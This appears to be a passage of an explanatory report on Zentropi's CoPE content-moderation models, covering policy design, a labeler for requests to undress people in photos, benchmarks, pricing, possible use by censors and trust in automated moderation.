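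The platform is meant for teams that know roughly what they want to catch but have no policy a model can follow. An AI agent helps them draft one, test it on sample posts and revise it. They can then publish the labeler, and their software sends it posts through an API. Zentropi said some partners without policy experts had raised their accuracy from about 60% to over 90% this way. It didn't say whether they measured the higher figure on new posts or on the ones they had used to tune the policy, which would overstate their accuracy.

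In November 2025, Zentropi published seven policies for others to copy and adapt. Its notes on the toxicity policy explain what it thinks makes a rule usable. Companies often define toxic content as content likely to make people leave a discussion, which forces a reviewer to predict how strangers will react. Zentropi gave the example of a comment that calls a proposal "a terrible approach" and asks to start over. One reviewer may see normal professional criticism and another a reason to quit, and that definition gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Zentropi's version lists things a reader can find in the text, such as belittling another participant, and exempts harsh criticism of somebody's work. Reviewers should find this easier to apply consistently, but Zentropi offered no data on whether it catches what actually drives people away.

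### The labeler for requests to undress people

Users of X had been asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Willner (2026) wrote in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that xAI "did essentially nothing about it until forced". In January 2026 he built a labeler to catch such requests. He described what he wanted to catch and supplied real examples from X. The first solid draft took thirty minutes, and he spent another thirty on difficult cases.

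Willner says the labeler catches one-word commands, coded phrases such as "show their natural state", hypothetical questions and requests in several languages. It does not flag requests to create a picture of a fictional character, because the policy covers only edits to existing images of real people. Willner concluded that platforms that fail to prevent this abuse have "decided not to".

The hour does not seem to include finding the examples, which took Willner longer than drafting the policy. He used a prototype AI agent to find them so that he would not have to read the requests himself. He said the labeler performed well on the examples from X but gave no scores. He had not tested it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. He also noted that the users on X were hardly trying to disguise their requests and would probably try harder once a platform began blocking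 them.

His criticism of xAI is sound despite these gaps. A filter that stopped only the blunt requests would have prevented some of the abuse, and the operator could have extended the policy as users found new wording. But the demonstration is much weaker evidence that the labeler would keep working against people determined to evade it.

### What Zentropi gives away and what it sells

Zentropi describes itself as a public benefit company, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its stated mission is "making the online world more trustworthy". A biography of Willner from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy center at the University of Colorado, calls the company "Zentropi, Inc.", which suggests that it is a corporation but does not confirm that it registered as a public benefit corporation.

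The Community Edition of Zentropi's platform is free and allows unlimited text labelers. The company also releases open-weight models that others can download and run. Subscribers pay for extra features. In January 2026 Zentropi added image labeling for subscribers only, using a new CoPE model based on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Subscribers could also download the new CoPE model.

Because CoPE's weights are open, an organization can use it without becoming a customer. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing* describes how engineers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, installed a newer CoPE model on their own servers in June 2026 to evaluate it. They had already done the same with CoPE-A-9B. In one check, they gave the newer model a policy against spam and a post promising $10,000, and it returned the correct answer in 0.161 seconds. Another Wikimedia team then used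 the model to refine its policies. Nothing in the record indicates that Wikimedia paid Zentropi or that the model was making decisions on live content.

Wikimedia's usual software for running LLMs did not yet support the new model, so its engineers first had to run it another way. Zentropi recommends a graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A small forum is unlikely to own one, but it can use Zentropi's hosted API, which has a free allowance.

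Customers also have a reason to return to the platform when they change models. Zentropi warned CoPE-A-9B users that policies tuned for that model might need rewording for its successor, and recommended its own tools for rewording them.

Zentropi reaches some platforms through Coop, a free moderation tool from ROOST. Coop collects scores from different classifiers and uses them to decide which posts to remove or send to a person. It needs a single score, where 1 means the post certainly violates the policy, but CoPE returns a label of 0 or 1 and its confidence in that label. The integration, released in February 2026, uses the confidence as the score when the label is 1, and subtracts it from 1 when the label is 0. A post labeled 0 with 60% confidence therefore gets a score of 0.40. A platform could automatically remove posts above 0.9 and have people review those between 0.4 and 0.9. ROOST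 warns that the integration cuts off text beyond 8,000 tokens, so it could miss a violation at the end of a long post.

Zentropi's model documentation and birthday post name no investors and give no revenue, staff numbers or subscription prices, so it is hard to tell how much money the company brings in. In October 2026, Zentropi wrote that "some of the largest websites in the world" relied on CoPE, but did not name them. It has published a case study on how Koko, a mental health service, uses Zentropi to detect people in crisis. OpenAI and SafetyKit gave in-kind help to the founders' research, which is not evidence that either invested in the company. The 2025 paper's Stanford co-authors were not necessarily employees.

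### Models and tools released in 2026

An AI chatbot's reply appears a few words at a time, so a classifier that waits for the whole reply may act after the user has read it. In March 2026, Zentropi released an experimental tool that scores text as it arrives. CoPE-A-9B produces 3,584 internal numbers at each token, and a small statistical model uses them to estimate the chance that the text will break the policy. To train the small model, Zentropi marked where the violation began in about 10,000 posts, labeling tokens before that point 0 and the rest 1.

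The scores jump around, so Zentropi smooths them with a running average. It recommends giving each new score a weight of about 0.3, but the figures in its demonstration fit 0.35:

new average = 0.35 × latest score + 0.65 × previous average

The demonstration used the 64-token post that insults an incompetent coworker. The average first passes 0.5 at token 32, in the phrase "a complete disaster". By then the writer has already called the coworker the most incompetent person they have ever worked with. The average drops below 0.5 at the next token and rises above it only twice more. Zentropi called the tool an early warning system and said each policy would need its own threshold.

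CoPE-B-A4B followed in May. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, which keeps it fast. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens, enough for Meta's full policy, which was far too long for CoPE-A-9B. Zentropi released it under Apache 2.0, a license that allows commercial use and modification.

The documentation includes a comparison missing from the 2025 paper, between a CoPE model and the general-purpose model it was made from. Both took the same test, with these F1 scores:

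| Area | Gemma 4 before CoPE training | CoPE-B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Drugs | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The training helped on average but made the model worse in two areas. The largest gain was on toxicity, where familiarity with Zentropi's unusual definition may again have helped. CoPE-B-A4B scored only 0.01 higher than CoPE-A-9B on average and did much worse on sexual content, where the older model scored 0.95. Zentropi suggested that customers fix this by adjusting their policies.

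ROOST welcomed the model as fast and cheap, and found in its own tests that a decision took well under a second. It also said safety teams lacked reliable benchmarks for comparing such models, especially those that accept custom policies. It repeated OpenAI's advice to use fast classifiers for most content and slower reasoning models for hard cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one of these slower models, and it also has open weights and accepts custom policies. Its 20-billion-parameter version averaged 0.75 on Zentropi's test.

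Quoted abuse is one of those hard cases. At a Stanford conference in September 2025, Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University presented research on posts that repeat a hateful view in order to argue against it. Bernard reported that LLMs typically mistook such posts for hateful speech in at least 15 to 20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the errors substantially. Gligoric's results are for general LLMs. CoPE-B-A4B answers without reasoning, so its users can't apply that remedy and would have to rely on a clear exception in the policy or send doubtful posts elsewhere.

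In September 2026, Zentropi released tools that rewrite policies automatically. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes three. The first takes a set of labeled posts, generates many versions of the policy, and keeps the ones that bring CoPE's answers closest to the labels. The second keeps the policy fixed and corrects labels that seem to contradict it. The third alternates between the first two until the score stops rising. The tools are normally for subscribers, but Zentropi gave everyone a few free runs.

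On Zentropi's own policies, the first tool raised F1 by 8.4% on average. If that is a relative increase, a policy scoring 0.80 would reach about 0.87. The third tool raised it by 11.2%, but Zentropi measured this against the labels the tool had corrected. Suppose CoPE agrees with the labels on 80 of 100 posts, and the tool changes ten of the other labels to match CoPE's answers. Agreement rises to 90%, although CoPE's decisions are the same. The new score is more accurate if those ten labels were wrong, but it hides ten of CoPE's mistakes if they were right. A customer can check which is the case by having people label some posts the tool has never seen.

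### Jev and CoPE-B-S1

Zentropi gained a competitor in September 2026 with the release of Jev, a general-purpose model for making decisions about text. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) called it "quite a cultural phenomenon in technical communities". He wrote that large LLMs could do the same tasks but Jev was much faster and cheaper. For a narrow, well-defined problem, he thought a purpose-built classifier would probably do at least as well as Jev. The same reasoning applies to CoPE, which is most useful to platforms with many policies or policies that change often.

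Zentropi responded with CoPE-B-S1 on 22 October. The model accepts requests in Jev's format, so developers can easily switch between the two. Unlike Jev, it has open weights. It can also check a post against up to 26 policies at once, while earlier CoPE models needed a separate run for each policy.

Asking a model several questions together can make its answers less accurate. For example, a model that labels a post hate speech may become more likely to label it harassment too. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still advised customers to rerun uncertain decisions separately before taking serious action. It also built software that processes a long policy once and reuses the result for later posts.

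### Two trillion free tokens

For its second birthday in November 2026, Zentropi offered the trust and safety community two trillion free tokens of CoPE-B-S1. Parasail, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, hosts the model and will charge $0.01 per million tokens after the free ones run out. The announcement compared this price with those of other models and gave each model's steerability, or how well it follows different policies. The last column here shows the cost of two trillion tokens, which is two million times each price.

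| Model | Steerability | Price per million tokens | Two trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 | $5,000,000 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01 | $20,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 | $60,000 |
| Jev | 0.622 | $0.042 | $84,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 | $10,000,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 | $360,000 |

So the gift is worth $20,000 at list price. The same number of tokens would cost $5 million with GPT-5.4, but a customer who wanted a cheap model would more likely compare CoPE-B-S1 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs three times as much.

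The saving matters most at large scale. If a policy and a post total 3,000 tokens, a platform making a billion decisions a day would use three trillion tokens and pay $30,000 a day. The founders' earlier estimate for a large model was $10 million. The free tokens would last such a platform 16 hours. A forum with 10,000 posts a day would pay 30 cents a day, so the regular price is already close to free for most small sites.

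The steerability scores come from Zentropi's own benchmark. Zentropi had called steerability the main improvement in CoPE-B-A4B, but the model scored 0.634, well below gpt-oss-120b. CoPE-B-S1 closed the gap within five months, which Zentropi credited to training on more areas of safety. The comparison leaves out the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by November.

### Use by censors

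A model that applies any policy it is given will also apply a government's ban on criticizing its leaders. Willner had raised this danger in his Harvard talk, and CoPE's design makes it hard to avoid. He has praised CoPE for reading a policy "without bringing its own strong priors", which makes it as useful to a censor as to a platform with unusual rules. Both also benefit from the low price. With a short policy, at 600 tokens per decision, screening a billion posts would cost a government $6,000.

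Zentropi's license does little to prevent this. The documentation for CoPE-B-A4B lists surveillance among its "discouraged uses", but acknowledges that the Apache 2.0 license permits broad use, so the list is only advice. A stricter license would be hard to enforce because Zentropi cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Parasail does not retain customers' data, which protects the people whose posts it processes but leaves less evidence of misuse. Zentropi says it welcomes work with researchers on reducing the risks of open safety tools.

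The best defense of releasing CoPE is that censors have alternatives. They could use gpt-oss-120b, which follows policies almost as well on Zentropi's benchmark and is also free to download. Withholding CoPE would therefore do little to hinder a determined government, but it would deprive small platforms of a cheap way to enforce their own rules. This defense weakens as Zentropi's models become better than the alternatives, because censors could not get the same quality elsewhere.

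### Trust in automated decisions

People may also resist moderation by a machine even when it is accurate. At the Stanford conference, Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School described several studies, published since 2022, in which people trusted automated moderation less than human moderation. Some of these studies did not involve LLMs, so his team ran experiments with them. According to Bernard, participants again rated LLMs below people as moderators. But when participants played users whose posts had been removed, LLMs that explained the decision and the rules helped build trust.

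Willner, who gave a keynote at the same conference, also suggested using LLMs to explain moderation decisions. He proposed letting individuals and communities choose their own rules, which could make a decision feel less imposed. CoPE suits the second idea better, since it returns labels and scores without reasons. A platform could use another LLM to generate an explanation, but without access to how CoPE reached its decision, that LLM could only produce a reason that fit the policy, and the reason might be wrong.

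Human review can also earn trust, but Zentropi's advice on it has been mixed. In May 2026 the company advised against using CoPE-B-A4B for high-stakes moderation without human review. In October it promoted CoPE-B-S1 for high-stakes decisions such as deactivating accounts, and suggested running the model again when a result was uncertain. A second run may catch some errors, but it doesn't give users a person to appeal to.
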